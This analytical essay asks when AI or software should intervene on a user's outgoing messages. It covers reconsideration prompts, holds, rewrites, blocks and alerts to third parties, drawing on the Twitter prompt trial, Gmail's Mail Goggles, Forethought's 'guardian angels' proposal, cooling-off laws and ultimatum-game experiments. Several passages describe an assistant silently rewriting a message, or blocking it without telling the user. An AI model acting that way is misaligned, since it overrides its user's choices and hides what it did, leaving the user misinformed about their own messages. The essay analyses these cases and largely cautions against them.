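# When AI systems should intervene on their users' own outgoing messages

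## What can an AI do to a message before its user sends it?

A program intervenes on an outgoing message when it does anything to it, other than deliver it as written, between the first keystroke and the recipient's inbox. A spell-checker intervenes, and so does a mail program that asks about a missing attachment. A program that uses a language model can also assess a draft's tone and guess at its consequences, so it can warn the sender that the text sounds hostile, hold it until morning, reword it or refuse to send it. The sender is the user whose message it is, and the recipient is the person or the public who receives it.

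Suppose an angry employee writes a resignation email to a manager at 23:40. The software has the draft, the manager's address and the time. It has no direct evidence on the most important point, which is whether the employee has meant to leave for months and has finally found the nerve, or will regret sending the email in the morning.

*AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to reach some goal. This definition fits rewriting better than delaying or blocking, which leave the text unchanged. It also fits an employer's filter poorly, because the filter doesn't act on the sender's behalf. Two of the paper's dimensions for classifying these systems are still useful here. One is autonomy, in the narrow sense of how far the AI works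 without the sender's supervision. The other is the optimization goal. A system built to make the employee likeable would probably treat the 23:40 email differently from one built to spare the employee regret.

### The forms, from weakest to strongest

The weakest intervention is a visual cue, such as a coloured underline or an icon beside the send button. The user can open it for an explanation but may never notice it, and sending still takes one click.

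An AI can ask the sender to reconsider a message before it goes out. It usually does this with a reconsideration prompt, a notice that asks the sender to review the message but lets them send it unchanged, such as "This sounds angry. Send it anyway?" *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a system for couples, intercepts messages that its classifier flags for verbal aggression and shows a pop-up before the partner receives anything.

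A hold delays delivery of a finished message, with or without a way to release it early. If the employee can press "send now", the hold is little more than a slow way of asking whether to send the message. Without that button, it blocks the message until the delay ends. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several ways designers have filled the pause before a user can open an app, including a breathing animation, a blank screen, the user's own face in the front camera and an instruction to rotate the phone three times. A related method limits how often a person can send messages. *Key to Kindness* (2024) describes a study of polarised discussion that used the "slow mode" of the chat service Discord to limit each participant to one message every two minutes.

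A suggested rewrite shows the sender alternative wording, which they may accept, edit or ignore. The ranking is only rough, because a suggestion leaves the employee more options than a compulsory hold does, but unlike a hold, it proposes changes to the content of the message. A suggestion can also improve the tone without addressing the decision to resign. If a program turns three furious paragraphs into two courteous lines of notice, the employee is still resigning and may now find the message easier to send.

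A silent rewrite is a change that the sender does not see before the message goes out. The manager receives a different email from the one the employee thinks they sent. The employee can't object to a change they don't know about, whatever options the settings menu offers. Hancock and colleagues point out that people commonly do not disclose the AI's part in a message and that the recipient presumably takes the words to be the sender's. In a silent rewrite, the sender also mistakenly believes that the words are their own.

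A block stops the message from going out through that channel. The sender sees a refusal, perhaps with a reason, but can still phone the recipient or use a different email account. A block's strength therefore depends on how many channels the program controls.

The last option is to tell a third party about the draft, meaning somebody the employee did not write to, such as a friend or the personnel department. This discloses a text that the employee had not yet decided to share with anyone, and deleting the draft does not undo the disclosure. The intervention may still seem mild, because the program can leave the send button fully working.

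### Where the program sits

What a program can do to a message depends on where it runs. A social media platform runs the servers, so it can refuse a post, but it can't act on what the user then writes elsewhere. A keyboard works inside nearly every app on a phone and can read the words as the user types them, but the app normally controls the send button. *Key to Kindness* puts its warnings about toxic language in the keyboard, and reports earlier design research in which participants discussed intervening both during typing and just before sending. A mail program has access to the earlier correspondence and controls the outbox, so it can delay a message as well as comment on it.

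Intervention works differently when an AI agent sends the message itself. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, counts any program that acts in a goal-directed manner as a personal AI assistant, and lists sending messages among the tasks that people outsource to one. Suppose the employee tells an assistant, "Let my manager know I quit," instead of writing an email. There is no finished message to interrupt, because the assistant chooses all the words. Its wording is a suggestion if it shows the employee the text before sending it, and a silent rewrite otherwise. Asking "Do you want this to go tonight?" is a reconsideration prompt. Not sending the message is a block, and if the assistant doesn't report it, the employee will believe that the email went out.

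### Who asked, whom it protects, and whether it can be undone

An overnight hold on an employee's resignation email can be a service or an imposition, depending on who asked for it. The employee may have set it up last month after an earlier outburst, which is an example of self-binding, or arranging in advance to restrict one's own later choices. The operator (the company that runs the mail service) may have switched it on for everybody. The employer may have switched it on to delay its own staff's resignations, possibly for reasons of its own. If a court has ordered the sender not to contact a particular person, the sender's wishes carry little weight. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) calls imposed friction "non-elective" and cites Twitter as a platform that has adopted it.

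One reason a person might ask for such a thing is the hot state, a passing condition such as anger, drink or exhaustion in which people choose differently than they do when calm. The idea owes much to Loewenstein (1996), whose *Out of Control* set out to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interest. It attributes this to "visceral factors", which include hunger, pain, craving, moods and emotions. A later review, *The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*, summarises Loewenstein's point that calm people fail to appreciate how a hot state will affect them, and that people in a hot state overestimate how well they are controlling themselves. The employee is therefore unlikely to think of installing a guard while calm at noon, and likely to resent it once in a hot state at 23:40.

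A user can consent to an intervention by asking for it, but consent has conditions. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes consent as a transaction in which one person agrees to another's doing something under a certain description, and counts it as valid when the person is informed, acts voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. The description matters a good deal for software. An employee could agree to "Hold angry emails to my manager until 8 a.m.", but a line in the terms of service about "improving your messages" would hardly cover rewriting a resignation without telling the employee.

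On one common view, consent protects autonomy. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are one's own, and distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act on one's desires. A compulsory overnight hold limits the employee's freedom. It is harder to say whether it limits their autonomy, because that depends on whether they would accept the anger as their own motive.

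Interventions also differ in whom they protect. A prompt about verbal abuse mainly protects the recipient, and friction on false news protects the public. A hold on the resignation email protects the employee's livelihood. If the employee never agreed to the hold, it is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice without their consent, for that person's own good. The encyclopedia's *Paternalism* requires that concern for the person's good be the only reason for interfering, but notes that mixed motives complicate this condition. They would complicate it here, because a program that cuts the insults from the email both spares the manager and preserves the employee's reference.

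Interventions rank differently by reversibility than by strength. A block is a strong intervention, but the operator can lift it in the morning and the employee can resign then, a few hours late. The delay matters more if an offer of another job expires at midnight. A silent rewrite can't be undone once the manager has read the email, and neither can a report about the draft once it reaches the personnel department. The employee's own message can't be undone after it is read either, which is the basic argument for intervening before delivery and the reason doing nothing is not automatically the cautious choice.

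An intervention's place on this scale doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it. The encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that writers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, though they disagree about what defines it. Even an intervention at the weak end of the scale can be manipulative, such as a pop-up with a made-up claim that nine in ten people regret late-night emails, even though the sender can still send the email.

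### From Mail Goggles to guardian angels

Consumer email had versions of these ideas long before language models could judge a draft. In October 2008, Google launched Mail Goggles in Gmail Labs, a menu of experimental features that users could switch on (Google, 2008). Jon Perlow, the engineer who wrote it, cited a late-night email to an ex-girlfriend proposing that they get back together as a reason for building it. After a user clicked send, Mail Goggles set a few simple sums to check that the user was in a fit state. BetaNews' *Mail Goggles a lot of $(@)!# fun, but safety net has holes* (2008) adds that the sums were timed and that the default hours were Friday and Saturday nights, though users could change them. With those defaults, a resignation sent at 23:40 on a Tuesday would have gone through unchecked. Using the time of night as a warning sign and arithmetic as a test may be reasonable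 for catching drunk users, but arithmetic is a poor test for anger because many angry people can still do simple sums.

Gmail's Undo Send followed in March 2009. Leggett (2009) explained in *New in Labs* that it held every message for five seconds, during which the sender could click "Undo" and return to the draft. It could not pull back an email that had already gone. If the browser crashed during the delay, Gmail sent the message anyway. The last straw for Leggett was sending an email to the wrong Larry, the kind of mistake a sender can catch in a few seconds.

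Google (2012) retired Mail Goggles in a batch of "less popular" experiments, but Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015) announced Undo Send as a formal setting, off by default for people who had not been using the Labs version. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* now lists windows of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Google (2010) also moved the Forgotten Attachment Detector from Labs to the standard product, in the same round that, eWeek reported, ended E-mail Addict, a tool that let users block their own screen for 15 minutes. People may keep safeguards that don't get in their way on an ordinary day and drop those that do, but these products are too few to establish this, and popularity in a menu of experiments is weak evidence of whether the features prevented regret.

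The fullest recent proposal is in *Design Sketches* (29 January 2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought. It describes "guardian angels", always-on systems that run on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and intervene when the person seems about to do something risky, unkind or at odds with their stated values. The system first gathers context, including recent keystrokes, the recipients and the user's relationship to them, calendar pressure and earlier commitments, and keeps this on the user's own device where possible. Detectors then look for common pitfalls, such as legal, financial, reputational or interpersonal ones, and separately for signs of a hot state such as fatigue or hurry. Depending on severity, the system may do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with its analysis or, optionally, alert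 a trusted outsider.

Forethought suggests a heated-email guard as a starting project. This plug-in for Gmail or Outlook would flag tone and other risks. At 23:40, it might offer the employee a review of the email after a cooling-down period, a calmer version, or a colleague's advice. The guard's responses do not include compulsory holds, silent rewrites or blocks. Forethought says its tools should leave people making real choices, and it calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels".

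The stated aim is "endorsement later, not momentary impulse", meaning that the sender approves of the intervention afterwards, when calm. This standard is attractive because it leaves the verdict with the sender, but it isn't neutral. The experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that rested people underestimated how much fatigue had driven past behaviour, including their own, and attributed it to other causes. The employee could make the same mistake at nine the next morning, decide that the email expressed a settled view of the job, and conclude that the guard was wrong to interfere.

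Forethought thinks no component is obviously out of reach, but it expects a major software project, possibly with significant running costs, and says that guardian angels probably need to be highly reliable before users will tolerate them. The main threat is false alarms, which are interventions on messages the sender would not have regretted. Most email is harmless, so many of the interruptions from even a fairly accurate detector could be needless. The note reports no trial of the design and no error rates.

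Forethought also worries that people could see guardian angels as "overly paternalistic", and proposes presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes instead of as an improvement on human judgment. That framing suits a message addressed to the wrong Larry much better than it suits the resignation, because a program can check an address against a contact list but has no comparable reference for deciding whether this employee ought to quit.

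## Do prompts to reconsider change what people send?

Reconsideration prompts change what some people send, but most people who see one send their message unchanged. The best evidence is a randomised trial on Twitter that Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). It ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021 and enrolled 219,052 users. The researchers meant the prompt to interrupt people when they were emotional, and cited earlier work in which Facebook users often blamed frustration or strong emotion for posts they regretted.

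### The Twitter trial

The prompt appeared when a user pressed "Reply" to send a tweet that Twitter's classifier had flagged as likely to contain harmful content, such as a threat, sexual harassment or a personal attack. It displayed the user's text, asked whether they wanted to review it, and let them send it as written, edit it or delete it. Only English replies to other people could trigger the prompt, and no user got more than two prompts a day.

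Before the trial, the researchers sent a sample of tweets that would have qualified for a prompt to outside annotators, five to a tweet. The annotators were able to label 1,929 of them. In 95% of those cases, a majority called the tweet toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. So the classifier was rarely wrong about tone, at least by the annotators' standard. But this is weak evidence about false alarms, because an annotator can see that a tweet is rude without knowing whether its writer will regret it.

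Users entered the trial when they first wrote a tweet that qualified. The software then randomly assigned them either to see the prompt, on that tweet and later ones, or never to see it. Both groups therefore consisted of people who had just written something offensive, which makes the comparison fair.

To find out what editing did, the three researchers each compared the text before and after in a random sample of 100 edited tweets. Applying their results to all the edits gives roughly this picture:

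| What users did after 100 prompts | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Sent the tweet unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it, leaving it about as offensive | 13 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

The prompt thus improved or stopped about 17 tweets in 100. Only 37% of the sampled edits made the tweet less offensive, usually by removing profanity or an insult. In 23% of the edits, the user changed nothing substantive. In another 18% they disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks, and in 9% they abbreviated one. Some edits replaced one attack with another, and 3% added a new one.

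During the trial, users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies each, while those in the group that saw prompts sent 5.80, or 6.4% fewer. Total replies did not fall (198.79 against 201.47, a difference chance could easily explain), which matters because a common objection to moderation is that it silences people.

The 6.4% fall is smaller than the figure of 17 tweets in 100, probably mainly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the control group sent about six offensive replies each but wrote only about two tweets that qualified for one, presumably because of the daily cap.

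The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying tweet, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The last figure is calculated from the paper's table, which lists 9,450 such users in the control group and 8,232 in the prompted group, although the paper's discussion gives it as 20%.

Replies from people outside the trial were also slightly less likely to be offensive. Of the replies to qualifying tweets, 3.1% were offensive when the tweet came from the control group and 2.9% when it came from the prompted group. Katsaros and colleagues attribute this to mimicry, in which people copy the tone they meet, so fewer insults draw fewer insults in return.

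Later evidence suggests that this kind of contagion is weak, at least among people who only read offensive posts. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid the offensive ones from half the users. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but the researchers detected no change in how much offensive content those users wrote. A hostile reply to one's own tweet probably provokes people more than a rude post in a feed, so the Twitter result could still be right.

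Grüning and Katsaros also cite earlier work on Facebook, which found that people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and notified them. Hiding a comment without telling its author had no measurable effect. Prompts may therefore work partly by letting people know that someone, or something, has noticed what they wrote.

### Fading and other weak points

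The effect of the Twitter prompt wore off with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of tweets at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, while the share they sent unchanged kept rising. The researchers grouped users by how many prompts they received in total and found that all the groups responded to the first prompt in much the same way. Users who got five or more prompts cancelled 11% of the time at the first, as did those who got only one. The decline therefore shows the same people responding less over time, rather than just the most abusive users making up more of those who received later prompts.

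Katsaros and colleagues suggest a partly benign explanation, that users had learned to check themselves and now triggered the prompt only when they meant what they wrote. They still recommend changing the wording and design from time to time. About half the prompts in the trial were a user's first, so the headline figures depend heavily on first encounters. Someone whose mail assistant questions them twice a week would be past the first encounter within days.

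People who offended once in six weeks and people who offended constantly responded equally to the first prompt. This also counts slightly against the idea that the prompt works mainly by interrupting rare outbursts, since the occasional offenders should then have responded more. Novelty or the feeling of being watched would explain the pattern about as well as people calming down.

Another problem is that the same classifier both triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. If it missed some disguised swearing, users who learned to add asterisks would be counted as more polite. More than a quarter of the sampled edits disguised or abbreviated a swear word, so this could account for some of the improvement, though nobody can tell how much from the published figures. The trial also compared only one design with no prompt, so it is unclear whether the wording, the pause or the extra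 click caused the effect.

Twitter employed all three researchers at the time and paid for the research, but they published several results that Twitter might have preferred to leave out, including the useless edits. Outsiders can't rerun the trial, and Twitter's own public summary is careless in places. It dates the study to late 2021, months after the dates in the paper.

### Less offence and less regret

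The prompt did not reduce later deletions. Users in the prompted group deleted an average of 18.02 tweets, compared with 17.96 in the control group. The researchers had expected fewer deletions, reasoning that people delete tweets they regret posting in haste. The trial therefore gives no evidence that prompts reduce regret, although it does show that they reduce offence.

The trial isn't good evidence that prompts fail to reduce regret, either. Users in the prompted group wrote about two qualifying tweets each, and the prompt improved or stopped 17 in 100 of these, or roughly a third of a tweet per user. The standard error on the difference in deletions was 0.41 of a tweet. Even if users would otherwise have deleted every tweet that the prompt improved or stopped, the trial would probably have missed the change among the 18 or so that people deleted for other reasons.

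Deletion is a crude measure of regret, because people delete tweets to tidy up and leave up tweets they wish they had never written. Offensiveness is also an unreliable guide to regret. A tone classifier would flag a message calling a politician a moron, which the sender may never regret, and pass a polite resignation sent at 23:40, which the employee could regret by morning.

An earlier and much smaller study, *Privacy Nudges for Social Media* (2013), focused directly on regret. Wang, Leon and colleagues observed 21 Facebook users for about three weeks, first with the site unchanged and then with one of three additions. Seven users got a ten-second countdown after pressing "Post", with buttons to cancel, edit or post at once. Eight got the countdown and a notice about how others might perceive the post, which the software based on a list of words rated from very negative to very positive.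 The other six saw the faces of five people picked at random from those who would be able to read what they were writing.

Some users changed what they did. One woman cancelled a snide remark because a colleague's picture appeared beside it. A man in the countdown group went from 114 posts to 17, and from ten posts on sensitive topics to none. He said the delay made him realize that many of his posts were unnecessary, but technical faults had also lost some of them. Users disliked the tone notices because they flagged words without accounting for context. One user replaced "damn" with "dang" in a post praising the Steelers, and another said the warnings made him want to post a lot of bad words and see what happened.

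Wang and colleagues ran no statistical tests and made no causal claims, which was appropriate for a study of 21 people with no separate control group. Some of their participants began to ignore the additions after several days, much as Twitter users later did. The researchers also explain that regret is hard to study because few posts lead to it, and fewer still do so before a short study ends. A trial would need either many users or a way to find the few messages that people regret in order to measure regret properly.

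### Prompts in private messages

*Key to Kindness*, the keyboard study, compared public and private messages in one experiment. In December 2022, 575 adults in the UK replied to provocative threads, including a family argument, in mock versions of Twitter and WhatsApp. The keyboard showed a notice when a draft scored above 60% for toxicity. The researchers varied whether the notice appeared during typing or on pressing "send", whether it locked the keyboard or the send button for 30 seconds, and whether it included the score.

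The keyboard flagged 203 messages, and participants revised 61.6% of them to below the threshold. In a control group without notices, toxicity hardly changed. Showing the toxicity score made no difference. The 30-second lock reduced toxicity further when the notice appeared at sending, but had no measurable effect when the notice appeared during typing. Without a lock, a notice during typing worked better than one at sending, perhaps because it is easier to change a sentence than to reopen a finished message that, as one participant said, "you've already committed to".

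Some of the gap between 61.6% and Twitter's 17 in 100 comes from the different ways of counting. A small edit could move a message from just above the threshold to just below it, and half-typed sentences that would have turned out harmless sometimes triggered notices. The setting probably accounts for much of the rest, because the participants were study volunteers with no real recipient to be angry with. *Key to Kindness* found no significant difference in toxicity between the mock WhatsApp and the mock Twitter, but fewer than one in five of the flagged messages came from the Twitter threads, so the comparison is weak.

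Most of the available figures on real private messages come from companies. Tinder shows an "Are you sure?" screen when its software detects language that a match might find disrespectful. Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021) gives the company's figure of a 10% reduction in such language in early testing, which is of the same order as Twitter's 6.4%. According to NDTV, Tinder also said that members who saw the screen were less likely to be reported for inappropriate messages over the following month. How much this shows depends on whom the company compared them with, because people who have just written something unusually bad will tend to behave better the next month whether or not anyone warns them.

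Dallas Innovates' *Match Group Launches ‘Are You Sure?’ Feature To Help Users Think Twice* reports that users have edited or deleted more than 500 million messages after such prompts. That figure is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing how many prompts Tinder's owner, Match Group, showed. It also combines edits with deletions, and on Twitter most of the edits people made after prompts were no improvement.

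Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) announced a feature for Instagram's private messages that blurs suspected nudity and encourages people to think twice before sending such pictures. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reported that in May, people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude image decided against it around 45% of the time. That is about five times the share of tweets that Twitter users cancelled.

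The two rates measure different things, though. Forwarding takes a couple of taps, so a person who backs out gives up much less than someone who has just written a retort. Meta gives no comparison group, so some of those people might have changed their minds without a warning. Others may have sent the picture later or through another app. The figure is still encouraging because the main beneficiary is the person in the picture, who gains whenever an image isn't forwarded, however the would-be sender feels afterwards.

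### Trying other messages and other moments

If the standard prompt's effect fades, a different text might work better. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, designed pop-ups for angry users about to share a false post. Each showed a pie chart of the emotions in the post, and most added advice on handling one's own. All the pop-ups they tested in Japan reduced people's stated intention to share, including ones modelled on what platforms already use. The most effective asked users to imagine their followers smiling when they saw the post. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people share when furious, so these results justify a field trial but little more.

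Other researchers have tried to influence people after they post. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) tested automated accounts that replied to insults in different ways. Only appreciative replies reduced later insults on both of the study's measures, while apologetic replies consistently made things worse. Well-meant interventions can evidently backfire, and it's hard to predict which ones will.

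The most ambitious attempt used chatbots. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users to talk with a chatbot about their online behavior if moderators had removed their comments and a classifier had also rated those comments as toxic. About 12% agreed, which gave 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that had no conversation and the rest to one of several kinds of chatbot.

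In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many found it condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made it more casual and had it open with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. One participant described loneliness and rejection behind the outbursts, and others asked for advice and thanked the bot.

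Over the following four weeks, however, people who had talked with a chatbot were no less toxic on average than the control group, and moderators removed their comments just as often. People who had reflective conversations improved no more than those who had hostile ones. Foote and colleagues suggest that participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or may have meant it but couldn't follow through. The reflective participants may also have seldom been toxic to begin with, which would have left little to improve. The data partly support this, since users with a more toxic record were more likely to have hostile conversations.

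The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because 893 people split among several chatbots and a control group are almost certainly too few to detect an effect the size of Twitter's 6.4%. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models. But many participants already knew that their comments were wrong. If the difficulty is acting on that knowledge while angry, as Loewenstein's account of hot states would suggest, then a notice at the moment of sending has an advantage over a thoughtful conversation two days later. No trial has compared the two directly.

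### What carries over to private messages

People will probably respond to prompts on private messages much as they do on public ones. If they can easily send the message anyway, most will, and a minority will use the pause to cancel or improve it. A prompt that appears often will probably lose much of its effect. Both findings appeared on Twitter and in the Facebook study, despite their very different designs, and neither depends on the message being public.

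Twitter's accuracy at spotting offence is much less likely to carry over. Its annotators could judge a reply to a stranger from two tweets, but friends and relatives have their own rules about language. One interviewee in *Key to Kindness* described a profanity-filled conversation in which he was comforting a friend whose partner had cheated. A prompt there would be tactless as well as mistaken. For the resignation email, tone is the wrong thing to detect, and no study here tested a prompt asking whether the sender had considered the consequences.

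Reminders about the audience are also much less useful in private mail, where they mainly help to catch a wrong address or a careless "reply all". The Facebook user who cancelled her snide remark had forgotten that a colleague could read it, but the employee knows that the manager will read the resignation.

Drafts of private messages are also more intimate than the messages people send. Some people in the keyboard study vented anger by typing messages they never sent, which the researchers call "phantom messages". A prompt during typing interrupts this harmless habit, and participants worried that a system would record words they didn't intend to send. This bothered them more on WhatsApp than on Twitter, and they also found interruptions more annoying on WhatsApp because people exchange messages so quickly there. So prompting during typing, which reduced toxicity the most in the experiment,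 is also the most intrusive timing in private messages, where people most expect privacy.

Prompts may also change how recipients read messages. One interviewee said that if an argument suddenly turned polite, she would suspect that the keyboard had suggested the wording and doubt that the other person felt that way. Another thought that an insult would hurt more if he knew the sender had ignored a warning. On Twitter these effects are spread across many strangers, but spouses and colleagues keep writing to each other. A trial of prompts in private messages would therefore need to ask both people, some days later, whether they were glad about the message the sender finally sent.

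## Does making people wait lead to better decisions?

Reconsideration prompts delay a message by a few seconds, which gives an angry person little time to calm down. Longer waits do change some decisions, and in one bargaining experiment a ten-minute wait seems to have changed most of them. Whether people decide better after waiting is less clear, and depends a good deal on what happens if they do nothing.

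"Cooling-off" can mean a right to cancel, where a decision is binding straight away but the person has a limited time to undo it, or a compulsory wait, where the decision doesn't take effect until the time is up. If a buyer does nothing, the purchase stands under a right to cancel but doesn't go through under a compulsory wait that ends with a request to confirm.

In 1968, the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before lending against someone's home. The final law instead let borrowers cancel until midnight on the third business day after signing. Sovern (2014), who recounts this history in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, found no official reason for the change. Both versions allowed three days for thought, but a borrower who had doubts and did nothing would have ended up without a loan under the House's version and with one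 under the final law. A model law that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970 went further in requiring confirmation, since customers who bought something away from the seller's premises would owe nothing unless they later wrote to confirm the purchase.

Some waiting periods end with the action going ahead, even if the review is unfinished. If the FBI hasn't completed a gun buyer's background check after three business days, the default is to proceed with the sale, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*.

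The designer of an overnight hold has the same choice. At 8 a.m., the program can either send the employee's resignation email unless the employee has cancelled it, or ask whether to send it. If the employee oversleeps, the manager gets the email only under the first rule.

### Rights that few people use

Few buyers use a right to cancel. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel within three days. About 35% of the 155 said that buyers never canceled, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. A 1981 survey for the Federal Trade Commission found no buyers who had canceled a purchase under the agency's rule on door-to-door sales. But only 28 of the buyers surveyed were less than very satisfied, so few had a reason to cancel.

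Buyers cancelled more often when sellers told them about their right to cancel. Among surveyed sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers aloud. Sovern suggests that many people don't read the notice, and that hearing about the right from the seller makes it feel acceptable to use. The survey can't establish that telling buyers caused the difference, because sellers chose whether to do it. One seller said it helped to mention the right to hesitant customers, who are probably the most likely to cancel anyway.

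People also stick with decisions for psychological reasons. Sovern points to research showing that they grow attached to what they have chosen, prefer to leave things as they are and discount signs that they chose badly. People also overestimate how likely they are to cancel later, so having the right to cancel may make them readier to sign. Of the sellers who answered a question about this, 31% thought it had that effect. An undo button could likewise make people readier to send an email.

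The right to cancel may be useful even if few people use it, because it may deter bad selling. A seller gains less from pressuring customers if they can cancel once the seller has gone. Officials in several states reported a sharp fall in complaints after such laws came in. Sovern doubts that deterrence explains this, since dishonest sellers have little to fear from cancellation if customers rarely cancel. In Michigan, which already had such a law, only seven of 68 people who complained to the state's consumer council about door-to-door sales had tried to cancel in time. Sovern was more even-handed in a later interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, saying that low use might mean either that sellers offer better deals or that the right does nothing.

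Deterrence helps little with the resignation email, because the pressure to send it usually comes from the employee's own anger, and being able to cancel doesn't reduce that anger. A right to cancel might deter a manager who bullies people into resigning on the spot, but otherwise it helps only if the employee uses it.

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used a cooling-off right within two years. This figure counts people, who may each have made many purchases, whereas Sovern asked what share of sales buyers cancelled. The two results may therefore well be compatible. Victorians rarely if ever used the right for retirement villages or building work. These contracts take a long time to negotiate, and people with doubts generally withdraw before signing.

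The age of a draft could therefore help an email assistant decide whether to hold it. If the employee has been rewriting the resignation for three weeks, waiting another night will probably add little, however angry the final version sounds. The assistant has much more reason to hold a draft that the employee began at 23:31.

### Ten minutes or a day in a bargaining game

Economists have studied delay and anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though this costs them money, and many researchers attribute these rejections partly to anger.

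Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 participants. The proposer could offer the responder either five or two of ten units. The responder decided at once and only then learned of a chance to reconsider. The researchers emailed 24 hours later to ask for a final decision. About 7% of those who had received the unfair offer didn't reply to the email, and the researchers let their first decisions stand.

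Some participants received one euro for each unit, and others received a lottery ticket worth one euro on average, with a small chance of winning €500. With lottery tickets, rejections of the unfair offer fell from 27.7% to 20.5% after the day's wait. With cash, they fell only from 42.6% to 39.4%, which could easily be chance.

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. In the lottery group, 11 of the 31 people who had rejected the unfair offer changed their minds, compared with 9 of 40 in the cash group, a gap that could be due to chance. Even the fall in rejections within the lottery group is only narrowly statistically significant, and only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction.

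The wait also hardened some people. In the cash group, six people who had accepted the unfair offer rejected it a day later, which offset most of the effect of the nine who relented. Holding a message overnight could likewise lead someone who had written a mild complaint to send a resignation instead.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found a far larger effect. Their responders saw the offer, then waited about ten minutes before making their first decision. Acceptance of low offers rose from under 20% without the delay to 60–80% with it. According to the 2010 version of the paper, they tested 168 students in Maastricht, half of them with the delay. Everyone filled in a questionnaire, the delay group between the offer and the responder's decision and the other group after the decision.

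It is tempting to conclude that ten minutes before a decision work better than a whole day after it. People who have already rejected an offer may not want to admit a mistake, and Oechssler and colleagues accept that this reluctance could have hidden part of the effect of their delay. But the two experiments differed before anybody waited, as the acceptance rates for an offer of two euros out of ten show:

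| Experiment | Accepted without a wait | Accepted after the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash, one day | 57% | 61% |
| Grimm and Mengel, cash, ten minutes | 16% | 75% |

The acceptance rates after the wait are fairly close, so most of the difference in effect comes from the first column, where Grimm and Mengel's responders were far less willing to accept the same sum. Their experiment had only 42 responders in each condition, and not all of them received a low offer, so the percentages are based on few people. Their participants also knew about the delay from the start and spent it in a laboratory, while those in the online experiment went about their day.

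A fair test would give everyone the same offer, make some people wait before deciding, and let others decide at once and revise later. Neither experiment did this. Waiting before committing probably works better than revising later, because the result fits with how rarely buyers cancel, but a ten-minute wait may have a smaller effect than Grimm and Mengel's figures suggest.

### Is accepting the better decision?

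Both experiments measured whether people accepted unfair offers, which is a questionable test of good judgement. One argument for accepting is that two euros are better than none, and nine of the 11 people in the lottery group who switched from rejecting to accepting gave a reason of this kind. One participant explained that they first rejected the offer because they wanted to get back at the other player, but that rational thinking later prevailed.

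On the other hand, people may want to punish unfairness even when they are calm. In some versions of the game, responders state which offers they would accept before they receive one. *Concession Bargaining* (Alberti, Fischer and colleagues, 2013) reports that people deciding in this "cold" way care about fairness at least as much as those responding to a real offer. In the paper's own experiment, with 288 participants, negotiations broke down about as often when people settled all their demands beforehand as when they bargained step by step. If people rejected offers only out of anger, deciding in advance should have led to more agreement.

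Being willing to reject bad offers is also useful because it gives the other side a reason to make good ones. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, proposers knew whether the responder would have to wait, and they offered somewhat less when there was a delay. Given how responders behaved, the most profitable offer was five euros without the delay and one euro with it. Responders still earned slightly more on average with the delay, though the difference could be due to chance. Over many rounds, they might have lost that advantage as proposers learned how little they could offer.

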